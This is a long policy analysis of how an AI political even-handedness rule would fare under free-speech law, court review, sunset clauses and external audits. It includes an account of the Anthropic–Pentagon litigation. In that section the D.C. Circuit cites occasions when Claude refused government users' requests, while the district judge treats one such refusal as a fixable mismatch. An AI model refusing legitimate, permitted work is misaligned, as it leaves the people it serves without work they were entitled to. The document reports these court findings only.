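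The government could answer that an assistant's reply is not the developer's speech, because no employee writes it and the developer may not know what it will be. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked whether a platform that leaves decisions to an AI tool is still expressing anything itself. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But a developer that trains its model to follow written principles about politics has made choices that look much like editing.

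Older cases are also split. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld a duty on broadcasters to cover both sides of public issues, because there were too few frequencies for everyone. In 1974 it struck down a law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. An assistant is more like a newspaper than a broadcaster, since its developer doesn't need a scarce public frequency. A binding US rule would therefore be at serious risk of being struck down. A requirement to test assistants and disclose the results would be more likely to survive, though courts have blocked some forced disclosures too.

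European law is more tolerant. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the closure of a television channel that had repeatedly broken a duty of political balance, emphasizing that the regulator was independent and that the channel could challenge the decision in court. An AI regulator's independence might therefore help its rule survive review in Europe.

Free speech law limits regulators' informal pressure as well as their rules. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, sue a New York financial regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views. The same principle would bar an AI norms regulator from hinting that a developer's other problems would go away if its assistant spoke more favorably about the government.

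### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, two courts reached opposite results in a dispute over whether the US government could punish a company for limiting the uses of its AI model. The dispute was about military purchasing, so it is only indirect evidence of how courts would review a regulator's rules.

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 it asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a "supply chain risk".

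He used two statutes, so the legal challenges went to two courts. One statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute in a California district court. The other covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Congress assigned challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

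Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is close to a textbook application of *State Farm*. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, prepared one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The official negotiating the contract wrote it, although the Pentagon's own regulations assigned the risk assessment to someone else. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, which the statute required Hegseth to consider.

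The reasons also changed during the lawsuit. The official first swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Lin also admitted an email from outside the record as evidence of pretext. In it, the same official told Anthropic, the day after the designation became final, that they were "very close" to a deal.

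Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She relied partly on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a business dispute cannot involve protected speech. She annulled the designation instead of sending it back for reconsideration, because its faults were serious and the government had not shown that annulling it would cause harm. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier.

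*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes government lawyers arguing at a July hearing that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her answer matters beyond this case because, if opacity were enough to justify a decision, a regulator could justify almost any decision about any large model.

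In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the other statute. The court found ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The Pentagon had also notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond.

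The meaning of "manipulate" was central. The majority read it as skilful control, with no need for a bad motive, so Anthropic's conduct mattered regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk.

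The different statutes explain part of the conflict. The government told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also read similar events differently. The D.C. Circuit pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin described one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a mismatch between the agency's work and a commercial version of the model, which Anthropic had helped to fix. The D.C. Circuit also saw uncertainty about whether Claude would work in a military operation, while Lin saw only one employee asking a question.

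On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The September ruling stands until the court acts. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

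The dispute shows how a president could bypass a norms body. A president who cannot get tariffs off the list could make federal contracts depend on how a company's assistant discusses tariffs. A company punished for objecting publicly would have a strong claim under Lin's reasoning. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the government would have a better defence if it wrote its demand into a contract and kept its dislike of the company's opinions out of the record. That defence would be weaker without a national security justification, because both courts accepted that judges owe the government some deference on security.

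### How often agencies win, and whether lawsuits slow them down

American agencies win most of their cases. Richard Pierce (2011) reviewed earlier research in *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?* and found that courts upheld agencies about 70% of the time, with surprisingly little difference between legal tests. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker (2017) found a larger difference when courts reviewed agencies' interpretations of statutes. Agencies won 77% of the time when appeals courts applied *Chevron* and 39% when judges decided the meaning for themselves. Courts may have applied *Chevron* to stronger cases, so ending *Chevron* deference would not necessarily lower agencies' success rate by the full difference.

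Win rates also depend on how carefully agencies work. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University counted about 250 challenges to agency actions from Trump's first term, and the government succeeded in about 22% of them. The institute covered prominent disputes and counted policies that agencies withdrew after a lawsuit as losses, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 70% figure. Still, many of the losses came from skipped procedures or thin explanations, which a careful agency can avoid.

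Critics have long argued that fear of lawsuits makes agencies slow and timid, a problem they call ossification. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in two studies. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) examined federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements did not seriously reduce agencies' ability to issue rules. Some requirements were associated with faster completion, perhaps because agencies prepared better or gave those rules priority. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, a period when courts became much more demanding. The department still issued many rules fairly quickly, and the evidence of ossification was mixed and weak.

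Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most of those rules were too minor to attract a serious challenge. He thought the delays fell on controversial rules with large economic effects. Counts of finished rules also leave out those that an agency abandoned or never started. The even-handedness rule would be one of Pierce's controversial rules, because a few wealthy companies and every political party would have a reason to fight it. The Yackees' results are more reassuring about routine changes, such as replacing old test questions.

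### Limits and values

Courts have a recognizable method for checking whether a regulator followed procedure and stayed within its legal limits. They can compare the statute with the rule, the evidence with the regulator's explanation, and the serious objections with the regulator's replies. Caputo observes that even when American courts examine the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than correct.

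Judges have no similar method for deciding how much political balance is worth, and their own politics can affect even the narrower test. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, 2008) examined appeals court votes on environmental and labour decisions. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were much more likely to call conservative decisions arbitrary than liberal ones, and Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern. The even-handedness rule would probably make this worse, because the positions on the list belong to the parties whose presidents appoint the judges.

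A court could still catch some of the worst abuses, because judges of any political leaning could see when the body had broken its own published threshold to favour the governing party. But if the body consistently applied a threshold of 10% public support, a judge would have little basis for replacing it with 5%. That choice affects which parties are heard, and a judge has no better democratic claim to make it than the body does.

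## Sunset clauses and reauthorization

Legislators have a better claim than judges to choose between a 5% and a 10% threshold, but they might not revisit a statute for decades after passing it. A sunset clause sets a deadline for them to renew it. American lawmakers call this renewal reauthorization.

A sunset clause also means that a norms body's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to pass a bill. Opponents of a permanent body would need a majority in the legislature to abolish it, and in the United States they would normally need the president's signature as well. If the body is due to expire, they only have to block its renewal. This gives the body a strong reason to answer its critics, but it also gives a few well-placed legislators bargaining power.

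### What can expire

Statutes use the idea in several ways, with very different results for the even-handedness rule.

| What the statute sets a date for | What happens if nobody acts | Effect on the even-handedness rule |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the body | The regulator closes, and its rules may end too | Nobody enforces the rule, even if it survives on paper |
| The end of a power | The regulator continues without, for example, its power to fine | The rule still applies, but breaking it costs developers little |
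| The end of a rule | The rule lapses unless the regulator adopts it again | The body must gather new evidence and consult, or the duty ends |
| The end of a budget authorization | The regulator keeps its legal powers and operates for as long as the legislature supplies money | The rule stays in force |
| A review | Nothing ends | The rule stays in force, even if the review finds it unfair |

Texas uses both the strongest and the weakest forms of sunset review. Most agencies under its sunset law close if the legislature doesn't renew them, while 16 river authorities go through a review that cannot end in abolition. A duty to review protects independence best because nobody can use it to threaten a regulator with closure, but legislators can ignore the findings.

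### The Texas process

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977, a year after Colorado adopted the first one. A Texas regulator that set AI norms and was due to close on 1 September 2029 would start preparing two years earlier. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), it would first have to write a self-evaluation covering its work, results and problems.

The Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, would then have its staff review the norms body. It employs about 30 people, and a review takes three to eight months. Anyone can report problems to the staff in confidence. Staff may attend an agency's closed meetings and read its confidential files, so they could inspect the norms body's current test questions without any new legal power. Misusing what they learn is a criminal offence.

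The staff would publish a report with recommendations. They have to consider whether Texas still needs the agency, whether a less restrictive method would protect the public adequately, and whether public participation has led to better rules. The commission does not take up individual cases or overrule an agency's decisions. It could criticize how the norms body compiles its list of contested questions, but a developer could not use the review to appeal a fine.

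At a public hearing, the norms body would respond to the report and anyone could testify. About a month later, the commission would vote on each recommendation, including whether to keep the body. The commission's decisions would go into a bill, which legislators could rewrite and the governor could veto. If the bill passed, the body could continue for up to 12 years. If it failed, the body would keep its full powers for one more year while it wound down. Its rules would then normally expire.

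The commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and merged or transferred another 54, so abolition has followed about 7% of reviews. Smaller changes are much more common. Since 2001, the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommendations for changing the law, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. By its own estimates, the commission's work has also produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received. The legislature might have made some of the changes without a deadline.

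Even abolishing a regulator may change less than it seems to. In its 2025 session, the Texas legislature let the state's Lottery Commission expire after reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions. The lottery continued under the state's licensing department, with a new expiry date in 2029. A legislature could likewise close a norms body and give the even-handedness rule to a government department, so the rule would continue without an independent regulator.

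### Why some states gave up

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?* counts 34 states that adopted some form of sunset process after Colorado and Texas. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the states' experience, found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended their sunset laws. North Carolina had done so as early as 1981.

The main complaint was that the reviews took legislators and their staff a great deal of time but closed few agencies and saved little money. Reviews also attracted heavy lobbying, especially from occupations that wanted to keep their licensing boards. Officials in states that kept the process often thought it had improved how agencies worked. Their opinion is weak evidence that it did, because officials who run reviews have reason to think well of them, and a survey cannot show how the same agencies would have performed without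 a deadline.

The complaint about workload matters less for a body that sets AI norms, because a legislature would be reviewing one important regulator rather than dozens of small boards. Lobbying would probably be worse, because AI developers have more money than most licensed occupations and political parties would also care about the result.

Legislatures have seldom tried sunset clauses in misinformation law, which is similar to setting AI norms in that officials may end up judging what people read. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) examined 409 laws, policies and proposals from 1995 to 2025. About a quarter let an authority decide whether information was true. Sunset clauses and compulsory legislative reviews were uncommon except in measures adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic, though the survey gives no exact count. Legislatures relied more on courts.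 Of the 97 measures that clearly let an authority decide what was true and had clear information on appeals, 68 expressly allowed judicial review or appeal.

Legislatures have little experience of renewing peacetime laws about contested speech, but some American legislators are willing to try sunset clauses for AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a June 2026 draft bill under which a federal AI standards centre would lose its powers after three years.

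### When renewal comes late

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with each other. It has support from both parties, but Congress has repeatedly failed to renew it on time.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, then let it lapse again for several days from 30 January 2026. On 3 February the president signed another renewal, which lasted until 30 September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A further stopgap extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Each extension was part of a bill to fund the government, so the law's renewal depended on budget disputes unrelated to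 cybersecurity.

The lapses seem to have done less harm than some people feared. In *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that companies' sharing of threat information and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse without the law. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, the security chief of a health-sector sharing group said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on the rate of sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads another such group, had not seen "too much change" either, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. Both men wanted a longer renewal, so they had no obvious reason to play down the damage.

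Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to cover the gap. Congress did so with the February renewal, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

A lapse mattered even less at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets in futures and similar financial contracts. Its statute authorizes Congress to provide money for a limited period. One authorization expired in September 2005, and Congress did not renew it until May 2008, in a farm bill passed over the president's veto. The next expired on 30 September 2013, and Congress had not renewed it when the Congressional Research Service published *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2017).

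The CFTC kept working throughout. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency retains its statutory powers when its funding authorization expires, and Congress continued to fund the CFTC each year. This kind of sunset clause poses little threat to a regulator and gives legislators little reason to meet the deadline.

When Congress does act, it can still use renewal to make large changes. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Reauthorization* calls the amendments that accompanied the 2000 renewal the most significant since the agency's creation. They kept most privately negotiated derivatives outside the agency's authority until Congress reversed course after the 2008 financial crisis. Both the industry and senior financial officials had wanted this exclusion, so it is hard to say how much the renewal deadline contributed.

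### How the risks add up

Frequent renewals let legislators correct mistakes sooner but make it more likely that a regulator will lapse by accident. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing, a regulator that needs one renewal in 12 years has a 90% chance of surviving that period. One that needs renewal every three years must get through four, so its chance is about 66% (0.9⁴).

This comparison assumes that every renewal is equally likely to fail, which may be wrong. Frequent renewals could become routine, while a vote held once in 12 years could attract grievances that have built up over that time. One of the four votes might also fall just after a bitter election.

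| Renewals in 12 years | Chance that each one fails | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90% |
| Four | 10% each time | 66% |
| Four | 2% each time | 92% |
| Four | 5% three times, then 30% | 60% |

Four renewals together carry the same risk as a single 10% chance of failure only if each has a failure rate of about 2.6%. These rates are hypothetical, and the Texas figure of 7% would be a poor substitute because it mixes agencies of very different importance and includes many abolitions that legislators chose deliberately. The calculation also treats failure as permanent, whereas Congress restored CISA 2015 both times it lapsed.

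Sunset clauses expose a regulator to political pressure as well as the risk of closure. Even a regulator that survives all four renewals has faced four occasions on which someone could demand a concession.

### Bargaining over renewal

Economists call this the hold-up problem. When one side badly needs a deal, the other can demand major concessions for agreeing to it. It can do so even if it doesn't want the regulator to close.

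In 2017, the Texas legislature's regular session ended without renewing five agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The Texas Tribune's *Here’s everything you need to know about the must-pass “sunset" bills* (2017) reports that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the Senate, had threatened to hold up bills to force a special session. He wanted votes on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session and added 19 other subjects for legislators to take up once the agencies were safe. The House approved the renewals unanimously in August, according to the Associated Press (2017), which suggests that the dispute was never really about the medical board. The bathroom bill did not pass.

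CISA 2015 shows that a legislator with little support can hold up a renewal. The House committee responsible for the law voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the corresponding Senate committee, refuses to let a long renewal through without an amendment on free speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes him saying that the amendment would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" to restrict speech. That concern is serious, and the *Vullo* case shows that courts share part of it, but it has little to do with sharing information about cyberattacks.

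Business groups have responded by trying to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, as Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. They lobby for CISA 2015 because it protects them. The even-handedness rule would cost developers money, so some might welcome its lapse, or support renewal only in return for an exemption. The norms body would then have fewer powerful supporters than the cyber law, so the mild effects of the CISA lapses may not predict what would happen to it.

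Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are worth this trouble. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) defends them as a way to learn from early results before making a lasting commitment, especially when a problem is new. Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) replies that repeated deadlines let politicians keep extracting support from interest groups. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, similarly argues that special interests have used must-pass sunset bills to make government larger, so Texas should stop requiring a bill to renew each agency.

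Nobody knows how well an even-handedness rule for AI would work, so it makes sense to set a date for reconsidering it. But the politicians voting on renewal would have a stake in the rule, because it covers how AI systems describe them. A committee chair could let the regulator know that its reauthorization bill will move forward once tariffs are removed from the list of topics the rule covers. If the regulator complied before the vote, the statute would contain no record of the bargain.

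Some bargaining would be legitimate. For example, if the body had left out a position with 15% support, a small party might refuse to support renewal until the law required the body to apply its own published threshold. That requirement would apply equally to every party and appear in a public amendment. A private demand about one entry is neither general nor public, so it amounts to control over the rule.

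### Making renewal harder to exploit

Staggered expiry dates can lower the stakes of any single vote. If the list of contested questions, the power to fine and the body itself all expired on the same day, anyone able to block renewal could threaten all three at once. With separate dates, most of the system would keep running during a dispute. But more dates would also create more occasions to bargain, so a statute should set only a few and keep them away from elections and budget deadlines.

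For most purposes, it is better to let the rules expire but keep the body. To renew a rule, the norms body would have to test assistants again, consult the public and justify the rule with current evidence every few years. Legislators could question its conclusions but would not have to vote, so a committee chair would have no vote to withhold. Regular review also suits AI norms because an issue that divides the public today may not in five years.

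Putting an expiry date on a rule makes it possible to repeal the rule by doing nothing. An American president who can dismiss the regulator's members could leave it without a quorum, and the rule would expire on schedule. Under *State Farm*, the regulator would have to give reasons for cancelling the rule that a court could examine, but a lapse might leave the court with no decision to examine. The statute should therefore keep the old rule in force until the regulator publishes a decision to renew, change or end it.

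Automatic short extensions do something similar for the body. If the legislature missed the date, the body could continue for 12 months under its existing rules but without power to make new ones. Texas's wind-down year has a comparable effect, and in 2017 it meant the Medical Board would not have closed immediately. If each renewal had a 10% chance of failing and legislators fixed four out of five failures during the extra year, the chance of permanent failure would drop to 2% per renewal. The body's chance of lasting through four renewals would rise from 66% to 92%.

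Extensions risk becoming a habit. Congress has to vote for each extension of CISA 2015, yet it has repeatedly chosen short ones, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes makes it difficult for companies to plan. Legislators could rely on an automatic extension even more easily, so the statute should allow only one per renewal. It could also guarantee the full chamber a vote on an unamended renewal, so that a hostile committee chair could not block it. This guarantee would be less secure in the US Congress, because each chamber can change its own procedures.

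Tying renewal to an outside report, such as an audit, would give legislators evidence about the body's work. It would also make it easier to recognize when a demand made in exchange for renewal is irrelevant, since legislators could check whether the report found a fault that justified it. But a report cannot prevent such demands. The Texas agencies that became bargaining chips in 2017 had already been reviewed by the state's sunset commission.

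Legislators could reasonably vote on renewing a norms body every 10 or 12 years, after an outside report, with one automatic extension. The even-handedness rule and its list would expire about every three years unless the body justified them again. If legislators did not trust a new body with such a long first term, they could set an earlier date for the first renewal only. Less frequent renewal votes would put less pressure on the body, but they would also leave the list less exposed to the politicians it affects.

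### Models trained under a lapsed rule

If the even-handedness rule lapsed for six weeks, as CISA 2015 did, most assistants would probably keep giving much the same answers for a while, as they would after a court annulled the rule. But developers can change an assistant quickly by editing its standing instructions. If the lapse came just before an election, a developer could lawfully have its assistant urge users to support one side on tariffs.

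Congress could repair the CISA gap retroactively because the law protects companies. Reviving the even-handedness rule retroactively would punish developers for answers that were lawful at the time, without correcting them. A late renewal should therefore apply only to future answers. Developers that trained a new model during the gap would need some time to adapt it.

A developer that thought the rule would soon disappear might spend less on balance in its next model, even while the rule was still in force. A three-year expiry would therefore weaken the credibility that Majone saw as the main reason for independent regulators. Keeping the general duty stable while reconsidering the list of topics would reduce this problem, because a developer could reuse most of its work on fair summaries.

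If only the power to fine expired, the body could keep testing assistants and publishing the results. Closing the whole body would end the testing, and slanted answers might return without anyone measuring them. The law should let testing continue through any lapse, perhaps under another independent institution, so that legislators could see what difference the rule had made.

The law also needs to cover open cases and leftover records. Without a rule for open cases, a developer accused of slanting its answers could delay the case until the body closed. Texas deals with this by preserving penalties and proceedings that began before an agency's abolition. It sends leftover records to an agency that the governor chooses or to the state's chief financial officer. That rule would suit a norms body less well, because an elected politician would be choosing who received secret test questions and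 companies' trade secrets. Sending these records to the national audit office would be safer.

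## External audits of the regulator

Before legislators vote on renewing a regulator, they need evidence about its work that the regulator did not produce itself. External auditors can collect this evidence because they have more time than a committee and can look for problems without waiting for a lawsuit. But they cannot cancel a rule or dismiss anyone, so their influence depends on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether a more powerful institution acts on their findings.

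### Four kinds of examination

A financial audit checks that a regulator's accounts are accurate and that it spent its money lawfully. A performance audit examines whether the regulator achieved its purpose at a reasonable cost. Inspectors general are American officials who investigate waste, fraud and misconduct from inside an agency, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In a peer review, other regulators or outside experts judge the regulator's methods against good practice in the field.

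| Example | Who appoints the examiner | What the examiner may see | What the examiner publishes | Must the body respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit of Ofcom | Statute gives the job to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO) | The accounts and the records behind them | An opinion, alongside the annual accounts | No, but Parliament can question the chief executive |
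| Performance audit by the NAO | The Comptroller and Auditor General, who also chooses the subjects | Any document the audit reasonably requires | A report to Parliament | The government must reply if a Commons committee takes up the findings |
| Investigation by a US inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent, in large departments; the agency's own leaders in many commissions | All the agency's records, plus documents demanded from outsiders | Most reports, and a summary for Congress twice a year | Yes, the agency must decide what to do within six months |
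| Peer review of a nuclear regulator | The International Atomic Energy Agency, at the host government's invitation | Documents, interviews and site visits that the host arranges | A report, usually public | No, but a second team normally checks progress |

A financial auditor would notice if the norms body had paid for opinion surveys it never received, but would have no reason to check whether the surveys supported its list of main positions. An inspector general could discover from the chair's office phone records that the president had called the day before tariffs were removed from the list of contested questions. Foreign broadcasting regulators could judge whether the scoring method was sound. Only a performance auditor would normally check whether assistants treat political questions more fairly than they did before the even-handedness rule.

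Peer reviewers often know the most about a regulator's work, but they may go easy on colleagues who will later review them. EU law requires member states to invite a peer review of their nuclear regulators at least once every ten years, so a weak regulator cannot simply avoid one. There may be too few regulators setting AI norms worldwide to copy this system soon.

Regulators also have internal checks. Ofcom, for example, has a Risk and Audit Committee, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) includes a report by the committee's chair. Such a committee can catch problems early, but it is part of the organisation it examines.

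### The National Audit Office's work on Ofcom

The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) is a full performance audit of how the regulator Ofcom and its sponsoring department were preparing to regulate online content under the Online Safety Bill, which was still going through Parliament. A team of nine compared these preparations with the NAO's published principles of effective regulation, analysed Ofcom's documents and heard from companies that expected to come under the new rules.

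By March 2023 Ofcom had 346 people working on online safety, about as many as it had planned in 2020, but it now thought it needed more than 450. It expected to spend £169 million by the end of the 2024–25 financial year and had not secured all the money. It had to produce more than 40 codes, guidance notes and other documents, and oversee perhaps more than 100,000 online services, most of them based abroad. Some companies worried about how much work Ofcom's information requests would create for them.

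The auditors concluded that Ofcom had made a good start and had taken the steps it reasonably could. They made seven recommendations, covering communication, finances, skills and evaluation.

The most important finding for a norms body is that Ofcom and the department had not settled how to measure whether the new rules worked, and that some of the data they needed did not exist. A norms body missing such data might never be able to collect it, because developers withdraw old models. Unless somebody records how assistants answer political questions before the rule takes effect, later auditors will have no baseline for comparison.

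Because the NAO was auditing preparations, it could not say whether Ofcom's rules made anyone safer. A newer NAO audit, in June 2026, examined whether Ofcom and the water and energy regulators secure good results for household customers, especially vulnerable ones. ISPreview's *NAO Finds Ofcom Must Improve UK Broadband Regs for Vulnerable Consumers* (2026) reports that the NAO found room for improvement. Comparing three regulators gives auditors a benchmark, which they would lack when auditing a country's only regulator setting AI norms.

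An audit has more effect when a committee uses it. In the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Dame Meg Hillier, then chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, said her committee has first refusal on every report the NAO presents to Parliament. It was about to question Ofcom on online safety. But she described its coverage of regulators as "a bit ad hoc". It examined the accounts of the tax and benefits departments every year but did nothing similar for regulators. She also said it tracked its old recommendations in an Excel spreadsheet.

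The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee thought giving the National Audit Office (NAO) wider responsibility for regulators' performance would stretch its resources and blur its role. But auditing a norms body once every few years would add only modestly to the NAO's work, and if the statute set the date, the audit would not depend on the auditors' other priorities.

### Disputes over what auditors may see

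Regulators often accept an audit in principle and then argue about its scope. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, can examine much of the Federal Reserve's work. But a 1978 law bars it from reviewing the central bank's deliberations, decisions or actions on monetary policy, or staff communications about them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered a one-off audit of the bank's emergency lending. The GAO published it in 2011 with seven recommendations, including stronger rules on conflicts of interest.

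Some members of Congress want to remove the restriction on auditing monetary policy. The House passed bills to do so in 2012 and 2014, and a similar bill failed in the Senate in 2016. Supporters argued that an unelected body was making enormous decisions in secret. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2014, objected that legislators could order an audit whenever they disliked an interest rate decision, which would put pressure on officials making the next one.

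The European Court of Auditors has a mandate to examine how efficiently the European Central Bank (ECB) manages its operations. When it audited the ECB's supervision of commercial banks in 2016 and its handling of failing banks in 2018, the ECB withheld documents that it considered outside that mandate. The auditors thought that they, not the ECB, should decide what evidence they needed. In the 2018 audit, they could assess how the ECB had designed its procedures but not how well it used them. The two institutions agreed on terms for sharing documents in 2019.

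British law restricts auditors' judgements more than their access. Under the National Audit Act 1983, the National Audit Office can obtain any document it reasonably requires, but it may not question the merits of an audited body's policy objectives.

The British approach would suit a norms body better. Auditors could read the emails in which members discussed removing tariffs from the list, which a restriction like the American one would prevent, and report that the members had ignored their own criteria. Members might write less down if they knew auditors would read it. Allowing access only after the body has made its decision would reduce that problem and, as with hearings, keep the scrutiny away from the next draft. The statute should also let a court settle disputes over documents, so that the body cannot decide what is relevant.

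### Protecting the auditor

A president who controls the auditor can hide interference with the regulator. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. Federal law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither.

Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again after 30 days. The law therefore gave them no lasting protection. It did require the president to give Congress a written reason, which could embarrass a president whose real reason was an inquiry into a phone call about tariffs.

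External auditors are also vulnerable to losing their funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports the inspectors general, and many of their websites went offline for a time.

The NAO is harder to interfere with. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and the government can remove that person only if both Houses of Parliament agree. The prime minister can propose a candidate only with the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair, who by convention comes from the opposition. A commission of MPs, rather than the Treasury, presents the NAO's budget to the Commons. A norms body's auditor should have similar protections.

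### Auditing the even-handedness rule

An audit of the rule has to check the body's list as well as the assistants, because an assistant that follows a biased list perfectly will still give slanted answers. The auditors should apply the body's published criteria to the original survey data themselves and see whether they get the same list.

The auditors would need their own political prompts to test the assistants, separate from the body's secret questions. They could randomly sample real users' questions, remove personal details, and invite writers from different parties to add more. Some prompts should come in mirrored pairs, such as requests for the best case for tariffs and the best case against them. The auditors would give every prompt to the models in use before the rule and to those in use after it, through ordinary customer accounts where possible.

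People from opposed political camps would then grade the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They would judge whether each answer set out the main positions fairly and whether it pushed the user toward one. Graders from opposed camps can agree on the direction of a slant even when they disagree about its size. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to rate models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

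The auditors should publish each camp's results, because an average can hide the fault they are looking for. In this invented example, overall compliance improves from 70% to 75%:

| Share of answers graded as fair | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the government | 78% | 90% |
| Supporters of the opposition | 62% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 75% |

All of the improvement comes from government supporters, while opposition supporters think the answers have become slightly worse. After the rule, at most 60% of answers can be acceptable to both camps. This could mean that the rule favours the government or that one camp's graders had become stricter, so the auditors should mix old and new answers and have the same people grade both.

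### How many answers the auditors need

Even if nothing has changed, two samples of answers will rarely give exactly the same score. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change that did not happen (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a change that did (the power). For a rise from 70% to 75%, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

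The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no grades vary at random. The last term is the square of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples the sample. Detecting a rise from 70% to 72.5% would take about 5,100 answers per group.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt are correlated. If the auditors asked 250 prompts five times each, and answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,250 answers would carry only as much information as about 420 independent ones. Asking more prompts is better than repeating the same ones.

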